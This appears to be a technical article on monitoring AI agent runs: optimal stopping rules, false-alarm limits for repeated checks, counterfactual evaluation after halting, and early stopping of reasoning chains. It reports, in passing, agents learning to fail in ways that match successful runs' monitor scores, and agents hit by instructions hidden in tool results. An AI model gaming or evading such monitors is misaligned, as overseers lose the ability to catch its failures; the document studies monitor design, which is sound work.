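A small check on each new agent would catch an error as large as GPT-5 mini's. If we let 50 runs finish after the predictor becomes 95% confident of success, a calibrated predictor should be wrong on two or three of them. At GPT-5 mini's error rate, it would be wrong on about eleven.

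### What to report

A report on a predictor should include:

- the model, sampling settings, budget and definition of success behind the estimates;
- pooled and within-task AUROC, with the number of tasks that have both successes and failures;
- a Brier or log score at fixed step numbers, next to the scores of a constant guess, task difficulty alone and step number alone;
- the signed calibration gap at each step, with the number of runs still going;
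- how the training and test sets divide tasks and, if the predictor is meant for new agents, results for each held-out agent;
- how many runs crashed, reached the budget or were stopped by a monitor, and how the scores treat them;
- error bars from resampling whole tasks and refitting the predictor.

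## Choosing when to stop by comparing stopping with continuing

Deciding when to stop a run is what mathematicians call an *optimal stopping* problem. Even knowing the exact value of a prefix is not enough to make the decision, which also depends on the resources needed to continue and the information a monitor will have at later checkpoints, when it can still stop the run.

### What continuing is worth

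At each checkpoint we compare two numbers. The *stopping payoff*, g_t, is what we get by halting now, which is 0 if we simply abandon the run. The *continuation value*, C_t, is the expected payoff of running one more segment and then making the best choice at every later checkpoint. If each segment costs c, then

C_t = E[max(g_{t+1}, C_{t+1}) | prefix at t] − c

At the last checkpoint only one segment remains, so if a success is worth 1, the continuation value C_t there is V − c. Working backward gives C_t at every earlier checkpoint. The best rule is to stop the first time g_t is at least C_t, regardless of the resources the run has already used.

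Suppose a task takes three segments, each costing 0.1, and success is worth 1. After segment one, the estimated chance of success is 0.15. Finishing would cost another 0.2, so committing to finish would lose 0.05 on average. But segment two will provide information that changes the estimate to 0.45 with probability ⅓ and to 0 otherwise.

| Value after segment two | Probability | Best choice | Payoff from there |
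|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | ⅓ | Finish | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 |
| 0 | ⅔ | Stop | 0 |

Continuing after segment one is therefore worth ⅓ × 0.35 − 0.1, or about 0.017, which is slightly better than stopping. This is true even though the value is less than the full remaining cost, because two thirds of the time we will stop after segment two and skip segment three, which saves 0.067 on average.

If segment two revealed nothing, the value would stay at 0.15, continuing would be worth −0.05, and we should stop. The value after segment one is 0.15 in both cases, so no threshold on the value alone can give the right decision in both.

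The decision also depends on what stopping is worth. If we can spend the money on a fresh attempt worth R after its own costs, stopping is worth R instead of 0, both now and after segment two. For R below 0.35, continuing is worth 0.017 + ⅔R, which is less than R once R exceeds 0.05. Even a mildly promising fresh attempt would therefore make stopping now the better choice.

### Learning the rule from finished runs

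For a real agent, nobody knows the probabilities in the table, but we can estimate the continuation value from finished runs. Finance has a well-studied version of this problem. A *Bermudan option* lets its holder collect a payoff on one of several fixed dates, and an *American option* allows any date up to expiry. On each date, the holder compares the payoff available now with the expected payoff of waiting. Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, estimate the payoff of waiting by least squares. Bayer, Redmann and Schoenmakers (2018), in *Dynamic Programming for Optimal Stopping via Pseudo-Regression*, set out the algorithm in full. For the repair agent, it would work like this:

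1. Let many runs finish without halting any of them, and record features of each prefix at every checkpoint.
2. At the last checkpoint, regress each run's realised payoff from there, Y − c, on the features of its prefix. The fitted function, Ĉ, estimates the continuation value.
3. Compare Ĉ with the stopping payoff for each run. If stopping is at least as good, replace the run's payoff with the stopping payoff. Otherwise keep the realised payoff.
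4. Move back one checkpoint, subtract c from every payoff, regress the results on the features at that checkpoint, and compare again.
5. Repeat back to the first checkpoint, then test the whole rule on new runs.

Suppose 60 runs of the three-segment task look alike after segment one. After segment two, 20 look promising, and nine of those would succeed if continued. The other 40 look hopeless, and all would fail if continued. At this last checkpoint, finishing has an average payoff of 0.35 for the promising runs and −0.1 for the hopeless ones, so the rule stops the hopeless ones. To find the value of continuing after segment one, we also subtract 0.1 from every run for segment two. The payoffs are then 0.8 for the nine successes, −0.2 for the eleven promising runs that fail and −0.1 for the 40 stopped runs. The average is 0.017, as before.

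With only 60 runs, the standard error of that average is about 0.04, so we couldn't tell whether continuing is worthwhile. We would need about 1,600 runs for 0.017 to be two standard errors above zero, but the wrong decision would lose only 0.017 per run.

The test needs new runs because the algorithm fitted the rule to the old ones, including their chance successes. The average payoff on new runs is an unbiased estimate of the rule's expected payoff. It also tends to underestimate the best possible rule's expected payoff, which no rule can exceed.

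### Realised payoffs or fitted values

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2001), in *Regression Methods for Pricing Complex American-Style Options*, regress fitted values instead of realised payoffs. Their method labels each run with the larger of g and Ĉ at the next checkpoint, minus c. In the example, every promising run gets 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 and every hopeless run gets −0.1, whatever its outcome. The average label is again 0.017.

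These labels vary much less than the realised payoffs, but that is no advantage here, because the fitted value of 0.35 is an average over 20 noisy outcomes and still contains their noise. Choosing between the two kinds of label is similar to choosing whether to train a critic on final outcomes or on its own later estimates.

Errors in later estimates affect the two methods differently. Suppose the regression at the last checkpoint gives the promising runs 0.55 instead of 0.35. The Longstaff–Schwartz labels don't change, because finishing is still the better choice for those runs. The Tsitsiklis–Van Roy labels rise by 0.2 for each promising run, which raises the estimate after segment one from 0.017 to 0.083. Egloff's *Monte Carlo Algorithms for Optimal Stopping and Statistical Learning* uses this difference to explain why the Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm works so well in practice. Longstaff–Schwartz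 only needs its later estimates to be on the correct side of the stopping payoff, whereas Tsitsiklis–Van Roy needs them to be accurate.

Regressing on realised payoffs also helps when the features leave out part of the history. Suppose the first checkpoint shows whether the repair agent has reproduced the bug. Runs that have reproduced it succeed 80% of the time, the others 20%, and the two groups are equally common. At the second checkpoint, the only feature is the latest test result, which is the same for every run, so the fitted success rate is 50% for all runs. If we regress on that fitted value at the first checkpoint, we predict 50% for both groups. Regressing on the actual outcomes instead recovers the 80% and 20%, provided the rule stops none of these runs at the second checkpoint.

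Egloff also describes a range of intermediate methods, which follow the stopping rule for a further w checkpoints and then use the fitted value. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's method has w = 0, and the Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm follows the rule to the end.

### How errors build up

Each regression depends on the ones for later checkpoints, so errors can accumulate as the algorithm works backward. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the choice of training states makes a large difference. In one example, they used an evenly spaced grid of share prices to fit a quadratic to the value of an American put option (the right to sell a share at a fixed price). The estimates grew exponentially with the number of dates, although the option can never be worth more than the fixed price.

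This doesn't happen if the training states are drawn from simulated trajectories, in proportion to how often the process visits them. The squared errors then at most add up, so if the features allow an error of ε at each of m checkpoints, the error at the first is at most √m × ε, apart from sampling noise. With 25 checkpoints, that is 5ε. *Learning Exercise Policies for American Options* extends the analysis to finite samples and also finds that the training distribution is crucial. For a repair agent, this is a reason to train on prefixes from its own runs rather than on prefixes written by hand to cover many situations evenly.

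Clément, Lamberton and Protter (2002), in *An analysis of a least squares regression method for American option pricing*, prove that as the number of simulated paths grows, the Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm converges with probability 1 and its suitably scaled sampling error becomes approximately normal. The limit is the best answer the method can give with a fixed set of features, but that answer may still be wrong. Egloff points out that their proof assumes exact ties between stopping and continuing have probability zero.

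Adding features can remove the remaining error, but it may require many more paths. Glasserman and Yu (2004), in *Number of Paths Versus Number of Basis Functions in American Option Pricing*, study polynomials of a *Brownian motion*, a continuous random walk. They find that N paths are enough to estimate the coefficients reliably only for polynomials up to about degree

K = ln N / (2 ln(2 + √ρ))

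Here ρ is the ratio of the later date to the earlier one. With ρ = 2, each extra degree requires nearly 12 times as many paths. In their simulations, the squares of the true coefficients summed to 1. With 128,000 paths, the mean squared error rose from 0.02 at degree 4 to 0.20 at degree 5, 1.5 at degree 6 and 9.4 at degree 7.

For geometric Brownian motion, the usual model of share prices, the number of paths must grow even faster. These are worst-case results, but they hold for a single regression with the right set of polynomials. *On the convergence of the quasi-regression method* (2017) also finds exponential growth when the payoff depends on several assets.

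The required number of paths grows so fast because a Brownian motion has no upper or lower limit, and high-degree polynomials take enormous values on rare paths. *A Dynamic Look-Ahead Monte Carlo Algorithm for Pricing Bermudan Options* (Egloff, Kohler and Todorovic, 2007) assumes that the state stays within fixed bounds. The number of paths then needs to grow only polynomially with the number of free parameters. A monitor's features, such as the share of the budget used or a probe's estimated probability, can usually be bounded too, and its payoffs are bounded, so the exponential requirement shouldn't apply. The general regression bound for 0/1 outcomes likewise grows only in proportion to the number of features.

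More flexible functions can capture complicated stopping boundaries that low-degree polynomials would miss. Egloff proves error bounds for any convex set of bounded functions with a finite *VC dimension*, which is roughly the largest number of points that the functions can split into two groups in every possible way. But the bound on the squared error contains the factor 16^w, which grows about 69 billion times larger when the method looks ahead nine extra checkpoints. Egloff calls the results "somewhat pessimistic".

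Requiring convexity also excludes neural networks, because a single network usually can't represent the average of the outputs of two networks of the same size. In *Convergence of a Least-Squares Monte Carlo Algorithm for Bounded Approximating Sets*, Zanger (2009) proves error estimates for the Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm without requiring the functions to have any linear structure. But these estimates apply to the best fit to the data, which training a network may not find.

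### Why decisions can be better than estimates

An error in estimating C_t matters only if it changes the decision, and the loss is then the gap between C_t and g_t. An estimate that is off by at most e can change the decision only when that gap is at most e. Wrong decisions are therefore rare if few prefixes have a gap that small, and each one loses at most e.

Belomestny (2009), in *Pricing Bermudan options using nonparametric regression*, turns this into a rate. The *boundary condition* assumes that for some constants B and α,

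P(0 < |C_t − g_t| ≤ δ) ≤ Bδ^α

If errors are at most e, the probability of a wrong decision at a checkpoint is then at most Be^α. Each wrong decision adds at most e to the loss, so the expected loss per checkpoint is at most Be^{1+α}.

For example, suppose the gap is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives α = 1. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, at most 20% of decisions are wrong and the loss is at most 0.02 per checkpoint. Halving the maximum error to 0.05 halves the first bound to 10% and cuts the second to a quarter, 0.005.

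Belomestny proves that this rate can't be improved in general. If no prefix lies within some fixed distance of the boundary, the loss can shrink exponentially with the number of training paths. The last checkpoint in the three-segment example meets this condition. The continuation values there are 0.35 and −0.1, so any estimate with an error below 0.1 leads to the right choice.

Belomestny showed this effect in a simulation that priced an option on the higher of two share prices. The option's true value was 8.08, and each of the 100 runs used 4,000 training paths. Too much smoothing in the regressions quickly made the fitted price less accurate, but the average payoff from using the same regressions as a stopping rule hardly changed, and even moved closer to the true value.

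The theorem requires estimates that are reliable at almost every state. A small average error is not enough, because large errors on rare prefixes can still cause wrong decisions far from the boundary.

Frequent checkpoints can also put many prefixes close to the boundary between stopping and continuing. When a run is hopeless, the best plan after one more segment is to stop, so its continuation value is −c, where c is the penalty for generating a segment. If c is 0.01 and 40% of prefixes are hopeless, that 40% lies within 0.01 of the boundary. An estimator whose values are 0.02 too high would let them all continue. Each wrong decision loses only 0.01, but a hopeless run that continues for 20 segments loses 0.2. Checking every ten segments would widen the gap to 0.1, and the same estimator would then stop these runs. But a run that becomes hopeless just after a checkpoint would continue for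 almost ten segments.

### Where text breaks the assumptions

Option pricing usually involves a few prices that follow a known random process. The error rates depend heavily on that small number of dimensions. For polynomial regression on m variables, when the continuation value has k derivatives, Egloff shows that the squared error shrinks like

n^(−2k/(2k+m))

apart from a logarithmic factor. With two derivatives, halving the squared error takes about three times as much data for two variables and 64 times as much for 20. For 4,096 activations, it would take 2^1025 times as much, so smoothness alone can't explain why a probe on those activations would work. A probe may still do well if only a few directions in the activations matter.

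Reducing the prefix to a few features avoids this problem, but most of these proofs assume a *Markov* process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. The whole prefix meets this condition, but a short summary usually doesn't, and the algorithm can then find, at best, a good rule among those that use only the summary. *Discrete-Type Approximations for Non-Markovian Optimal Stopping Problems* (Bezerra, Ohashi and colleagues, 2017) extends the Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm to processes that depend on their whole history. It treats the full record of past random movements as the state, which again makes the state very large. The processes it covers are also continuous and driven by Brownian motion, whereas a single token can sharply change the value of a text.

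A bank that knows the process can simulate as many paths as its computing budget allows, from any state. Egloff and colleagues generate new continuations for every regression, so the errors at later checkpoints are independent of the new data. We can sample new continuations from a language model too, but continuing a repair run takes a lot of computation, so we would probably reuse one set of runs at every checkpoint, as Longstaff and Schwartz do.

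When there are few runs, it may help to fit one function for all checkpoints, with the step number as an input. With 100 checkpoints and 20 features, separate regressions would have 2,000 weights in total, while a shared function could have far fewer. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analyse a version of this method for financial options and show that its error is within a constant factor of the smallest error possible with the chosen features.

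The proofs also assume that the process stays the same, so we would need new runs after updating the agent. If only the costs change, we can reuse the old runs and repeat the backward calculation with the new value of c.

### When missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Costs affect the threshold directly when a monitor looks for harmful output. Let p be the probability that the finished output would be harmful, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. If there is only one checkpoint, halting costs (1 − p)F on average and letting the output finish costs pM. Halting is therefore better when

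p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of missed harm, with a false alarm costing 1 | Halt when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

In the last row, 99 out of 100 halts exactly at the threshold are false alarms, yet halting is still no worse on average than continuing. The estimates must also be accurate at very low probabilities. If the true p is 0.02 and the monitor estimates 0.005, the error is only 0.015, but it changes the decision from halting to continuing.

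Being able to check again raises the threshold for halting, but by less when more of the harm can happen before the next check. Suppose a missed harm is a loss of 10, a false alarm is a loss of 1, and the probability of harm is p = 0.2. With no further checkpoint, we should halt, because the expected loss is 0.8 if we halt and 2 if we continue. Now suppose we will know for certain after the next segment whether the output is harmful, but if it is, a reader who sees that segment suffers a loss of 3. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than from halting now, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.25. If the segment could cause a loss of 5 instead, the expected loss from waiting would be 1 and we should halt immediately.

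The Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm can use these costs with one change. The holder of an option knows what exercising it today would pay, but a monitor doesn't know whether halting would be a false alarm. The payoff from stopping, like the payoff from continuing, is therefore an expected value, −(1 − p)F, and needs its own regression. Finished runs provide the labels for this regression because they show which outputs were harmless.

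Minimising the expected cost doesn't limit how many good runs the rule halts. In the three-segment example, raising the cost of a segment from 0.1 to 0.12 lowers the continuation value after segment one to −0.01. The best rule then stops every run at that point, including the 15% that would have succeeded. Keeping false alarms below a fixed rate requires a separate constraint that holds across all the checkpoints together.

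## Limiting false alarms when a monitor checks repeatedly

Suppose a monitor checks each run 20 times, and each check has a 1% chance of halting a run that would have succeeded. If the checks are independent, the monitor halts 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of the runs that would have succeeded, which is its false-alarm rate over whole runs.

Successive checks are rarely independent, because they cover mostly the same text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a false-alarm rate of p per check can give any rate from p to np over a run with n checks. In our example, the whole-run rate is 1% if every check flags the same runs and 20% if no run is flagged twice.

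### Simple corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of checks. To keep the total rate within 5% over 20 checks, each check is allowed 0.25%. The total then can't exceed 5%, however the checks are related. If they are independent, the total is 4.9%, close to the limit. But if every check falsely flags the same runs, the total is only 0.25%, so the monitor is 20 times stricter than necessary and misses failures it could have caught.

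Bonferroni also requires setting a maximum number of checks in advance. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) avoids this by giving the nth check a share 1/(n(n + 1)) of the allowed false-alarm rate. These shares never add up to more than 1, but the 20th check gets only 1/420 of the allowed rate.

Setting the threshold using whole runs is less wasteful. A monitor with a fixed threshold halts a run exactly when the run's highest risk score crosses it, so we can record the highest score in each finished successful run and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. These maxima already reflect any correlation between checks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, with a small correction for limited data. If k of n successful runs exceed the threshold, they require (k + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most the allowed rate. With 99 runs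 and a limit of 5%, at most four runs may exceed the threshold.

### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, combine all the scores in a run so far instead of using only the worst one. They treat halting as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is "this run will succeed", so a false alarm is a wrongly rejected null. After each step:

1. a verifier, such as a process reward model or another language model, scores the run so far;
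2. E-valuator computes how much more likely the whole sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones:

   M_t = P(scores so far | failure) / P(scores so far | success)

3. it halts the run if M_t reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed false-alarm rate.

For example, suppose each score is either low or high, independently of the others, and 60% of scores are low in failed runs, compared with 30% in successful ones. Each low score multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so five low scores in a row are enough to halt a run. A typical failed run also has some high scores, so it takes roughly 16 steps to reach the threshold.

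### Why the ratio rarely becomes large

In successful runs, the average factor in this example is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 1, so the ratio is a martingale. It is also never negative. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $20. Fair bets keep the average at $1 under any such plan. If the chance of reaching $20 is q, those cases alone contribute at least 20q to the average, so q is at most 1/20.

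By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. This holds however many checks we make, whenever we make them, and however strongly the scores are correlated. We don't need to fix the number of checks in advance. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) describes the general tool, an *e-process*, which is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever stopping rule we use.

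Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the probability of success. If V is the probability of success given the scores so far and π is the agent's overall success rate, then

M_t = (1 − V)/V × π/(1 − π)

For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, M_t reaches 20 when V falls to about 0.07. So if the estimates of V are accurate, we can halt at any checkpoint where V is 0.07 or less and lose at most 5% of the successes.

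The right threshold depends heavily on π. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example where 99% of runs have a success probability of 0.005 and the rest have 0.5. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, halting every run that scores below 0.01 does not limit false alarms to 1%. It halts half of the runs that would have succeeded, because half of all successes come from the large group with low scores. For a 1% limit, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.0001.

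### When the ratio is estimated

Nobody knows the true distributions of scores, so E-valuator estimates the ratio from labelled runs. For each step, it fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the scores so far, then converts the prediction into that ratio with the formula above.

An estimated ratio may not be a martingale. Suppose that in the example we underestimate the share of low scores in successful runs as 25% instead of 30%. Each low score then multiplies the ratio by 2.4 and each high score by 0.53, so the average factor in successful runs is 1.093. After 20 steps the average ratio is about 6, and the limit on the false alarm rate over those steps rises from 5% to 30%.

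E-valuator therefore holds out half of its labelled runs to choose the threshold. It records the highest estimated ratio in each successful held-out run and sets the threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is at most α. The δ allows for the chance that the held-out runs are unrepresentative. This step is valid for any score, so the guarantee comes from the held-out runs rather than from Ville's inequality. If the ratio is badly estimated, the guarantee still holds, but the monitor catches fewer failures.

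The number of successful runs needed is at least

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

With α = δ = 0.05, the minimum is 59 successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues divide a total limit of 5% into α = 0.045 and δ = 0.005, which requires 116. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, getting 116 takes about 390 labelled runs, because half of the runs are used to fit the ratio. With too few runs, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never halts. Gao had the same problem on a benchmark of web tasks, where 23 independent safe cases were too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit.

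### Tests against other rules

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of maths problems and questions, using 20% of the data for calibration. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Rule | Successful runs halted | Failed runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, halt below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
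| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, threshold from held-out runs | 12% | 36% |

The fourth baseline, a recalibrated verifier score, also exceeded the false-alarm limit. E-valuator stayed within it on all six datasets and caught at least as many failures as any other rule that did. But the last two rows compare the rules at different false-alarm rates. The verifier score with a held-out threshold raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, possibly because the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, gives only a few distinct scores.

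On the MATH competition problems, one setting of E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens and solved 49% of the problems, compared with 57% without halting. It produced only about 2% more correct answers per token than running without halting. The other verifier-based rules used over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

Schirmer and colleagues tested E-valuator independently on MATH. With solutions by Mistral-7B, the version with a threshold of 1/α exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, while the version with a held-out threshold stayed within them. A single calibrated threshold on the raw score caught about as many failures as the held-out version and caught them earlier, after about half of the steps. Sadhuka and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because the two groups used different reward models. The timing comparison covers only the failures each rule caught, so a rule that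 catches additional failures late in a run looks slower.

The verifier mattered more than the rule. With false alarms near 30%, monitors that used a process reward model caught over 90% of Mistral's failures, while those that used Mistral's own token probabilities caught about 50%.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets on simple events in an agent's log instead of verifier scores. It combines conditions such as repeated failed actions and tool errors, and accumulates evidence when these occur more often than a reference rate. With the paper's settings, each step that meets the conditions raises the evidence by 6.5%, and the threshold is 100, so the monitor can't halt a run before step 73. On 120 software repair runs by Ministral 3 8B, it halted 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes, and saved 34% of the tokens. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%,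 but with only 22 successes, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

### What the guarantees leave out

Many of a monitor's alarms can be wrong even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 900 of an agent's 1,000 runs would succeed if left to finish, and a monitor halts 5% of those and half of the other 100. It halts 45 good runs and 50 bad ones, so nearly half of its alarms are wrong.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over all successful runs. If a tenth of the successes are on hard tasks, a monitor could halt 41% of those and 1% of the rest and still have an overall rate of 5%. This pattern is plausible when a verifier's scores mostly reflect how difficult the task is. Limiting the rate for each type of task requires enough successful runs of each type.

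**New tasks and changed models.** All these methods assume that successful runs in deployment resemble those used for calibration. New tasks or an updated agent can change the scores of successful runs, and the old threshold may then halt far more of them. Gao tested monitors of an agent exposed to malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, counting a case as a false alarm if any of ten attempts at it raised an alarm. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this increase, because the ratio still compares scores with the old distribution of successful runs.

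If reinforcement learning penalises an agent for alarms, the agent may learn to fail in ways that get the same monitor scores as successful runs. The monitor can then miss almost every failure while its false-alarm rate stays within the limit.

**Missed failures.** Limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that a monitor catches failures, since a monitor that never halts has no false alarms. Even a monitor with a good AUROC may catch few failures at a strict threshold. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt carried out the malicious instructions. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would limit missed failures instead, and some abort rules for agents do limit them. The false-alarm rate then depends on the verifier's accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues found that this rate was high when they required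 few misses, particularly for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

A guarantee may not cover the final outcome. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) needs no labelled runs. It limits the chance of an alarm when the monitored signal has no systematic drift, but not the chance that stopping early gives a wrong answer.

### Counting false alarms after halting begins

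Once a monitor starts halting runs, we can't see how those runs would have ended, so we can't count its false alarms. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan.

Unlike a fixed budget, a monitor halts runs based on its own scores, so we never see how those runs would have ended. Recalibrating on the runs that finished can therefore make the monitor stricter each time. Suppose it halts 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and we then set a new threshold using only the successes that finished. These all scored below the old threshold, so a new threshold that would halt 5% of them must be lower. The monitor now halts 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the runs that would have succeeded. After ten calibrations it halts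 40%, although the measured rate is 5% each time.

We can estimate the false-alarm rate by letting a random share of flagged runs finish. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 1,000 runs, and we let each flagged run continue with probability 0.1. Twenty of them finish, and five succeed. Each finished run represents ten flagged runs, so we estimate that 50 of the 200 would have succeeded. If 550 of the 800 unflagged runs succeed, the estimated false-alarm rate is 50/(50 + 550), or 8.3%. With only 20 flagged runs finished, the 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 15%.

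The random choice should happen once per run, at the first alarm. If we chose again at every alarm, a run with five alarms would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finishing. We also shouldn't tell the agent about the choice, since that could change how it continues.

Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe used this method for fraud detection. In one example, the system flags 100,000 of a million payments and lets 5% of them through. Of the 5,000 released payments, 1,000 are legitimate, which implies about 20,000 legitimate payments among those flagged. Another 890,000 legitimate payments were not flagged, so the false-alarm rate is about 2.2%.

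Releasing every flagged payment at the same rate uses much of the budget on obvious fraud. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold and very few of the riskiest, and weighting each released payment by 1 divided by its probability of release. The system must record that probability at the time. The estimates remain unbiased but can be very noisy, because a single success released with probability 0.01 counts as 100 successes. The same weights correct the data for training the next predictor.

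### When a flagged run is too dangerous to continue

The only downside of letting a flagged repair run finish is usually the extra compute. But an agent that may be about to delete a production database shouldn't continue on the live system, even if only a small random sample of flagged runs is allowed to finish. One alternative is to save the state when the monitor halts the run and continue from a copy in a sandbox, where the agent's actions have no outside effects.

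*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on gates that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. The log of 7,200 runs came from a system without refusals, so it had no record of what agents do after a refusal. The researchers restored the saved states of the runs that each gate would have blocked and continued only those. They reached the same decisions about both gates as live tests did, with half as many agent calls. A random sample of the blocked runs can replace the full set.

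The sandbox must behave like the live system. If the distributions of continuations in the two systems differ by at most γ in total variation distance, the estimated probability of harm is off by at most γ times the share of runs that were continued. With γ = 0.1 and 20% of runs continued, the error is at most 0.02. But a sandbox may not be able to reproduce a customer's reply or an outside service's response. In medicine, withdrawing treatment can make it impossible to learn whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements for such cases. People could judge halted agent runs the same way, but their judgements would be guesses about outcomes no one observed.

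Where it is safe, we can also collect data with halting switched off. Zhao and colleagues point out that logs from a permissive gate can be used to evaluate a stricter one, but not the reverse. The logs should record when any harm occurred. Without that timing, their upper bound on harm under a halting gate rose by up to 2.5 times, because they couldn't tell whether the halt would have come soon enough to prevent the harm.

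## Stopping a chain of reasoning once its answer is settled

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and often keeps writing after it has reached the answer it will give. To save the extra tokens, we only need to know whether more reasoning would change the answer, not whether the answer is right. Suppose the correct answer is 14, but the model has settled on 12 and would still answer 12 after another 3,000 tokens. Stopping now gives the same wrong answer with less computation.

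*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) describes this pattern in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began. A wrong option took the lead after the first quarter of the reasoning and kept it to the end.

### Agreement and correctness

Suppose we interrupt a chain at step t and force the model to answer. *Agreement* is the probability that this forced answer matches the one the model would give after finishing its reasoning. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key, so any finished chain can supply training labels.

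High agreement also limits how much accuracy we can lose. Stopping changes the score only if the forced and final answers differ, so 95% agreement means a loss of at most 5 percentage points. The actual loss is usually smaller. Suppose 90 of 100 chains already have their final answer. If the other ten continued, five would go from wrong to right, two from right to wrong, and three from one wrong answer to another. Stopping all 100 now would lower accuracy by 3 points, compared with the limit of 10.

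The value of a prefix, meaning the chance that the chain will end with the right answer if it continues, isn't enough to decide whether to stop. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives the example of two chains that each have a value of 50%. If we stop them now, the first has a 75% chance of being right and the second 25%. Stopping therefore improves the first chain's chance of being right and reduces the second's, even though their values are the same.

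### How early answers settle

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded when its answer last changed. Forced answers often change for a sentence or two and then change back, so the researchers also counted changes in a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

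With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. A live monitor can't identify the last change as it happens, so it will usually save fewer tokens than that. These figures also combine very different tasks. After smoothing, the answer never changed in 99% of tool-choice tasks, 67% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of maths problems.

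*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that answers settled much later in its tests. Of the trials that ended with the right answer, fewer than 5% had it after the first step, and accuracy then rose gradually.

### Signals for stopping

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe the procedure that most stopping methods share:

1. choose checkpoints, such as every 128 tokens or each time the model writes "wait";
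2. score whether the reasoning so far is enough;
3. apply a rule to the score, such as a threshold;
4. if the rule says stop, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model answer.

The methods differ mainly in the score they use. One such score is the entropy of the forced answer, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possibilities. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) uses only the first token after the end-of-reasoning marker, so each check needs almost no extra text. Its method stops the chain when the entropy stabilizes, even at a high value, so it can also end a chain that is stuck between two answers.

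Another option is to generate complete trial answers and stop when several in a row agree. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), one such method, Answer Convergence, cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's token use by 91% on five maths and science benchmarks, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. Trial answers also use tokens. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, used 31% more tokens than full reasoning on a Nemotron model.

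Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, first checks whether the latest reasoning step repeats the previous one. If it does, PUMA prompts the model for trial answers and stops the reasoning only if they are confident and consistent. Across five models, PUMA saved 26% of the tokens without lowering average accuracy.

A probe can avoid the need for trial answers. Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe on hidden states to predict whether the current answer would match the final one. On Qwen3-4B, stopping based on the probe saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. A probe trained on all their tasks together did about as well as probes trained separately on each task.

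*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts agreement from token probabilities instead. Its classifier uses features such as how often the leading answer has changed and whether confidence is still rising. With Qwen3-8B, it cut reasoning on medical exam questions from 2,412 to 549 tokens, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.8%. On MATH500, it roughly halved the reasoning, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

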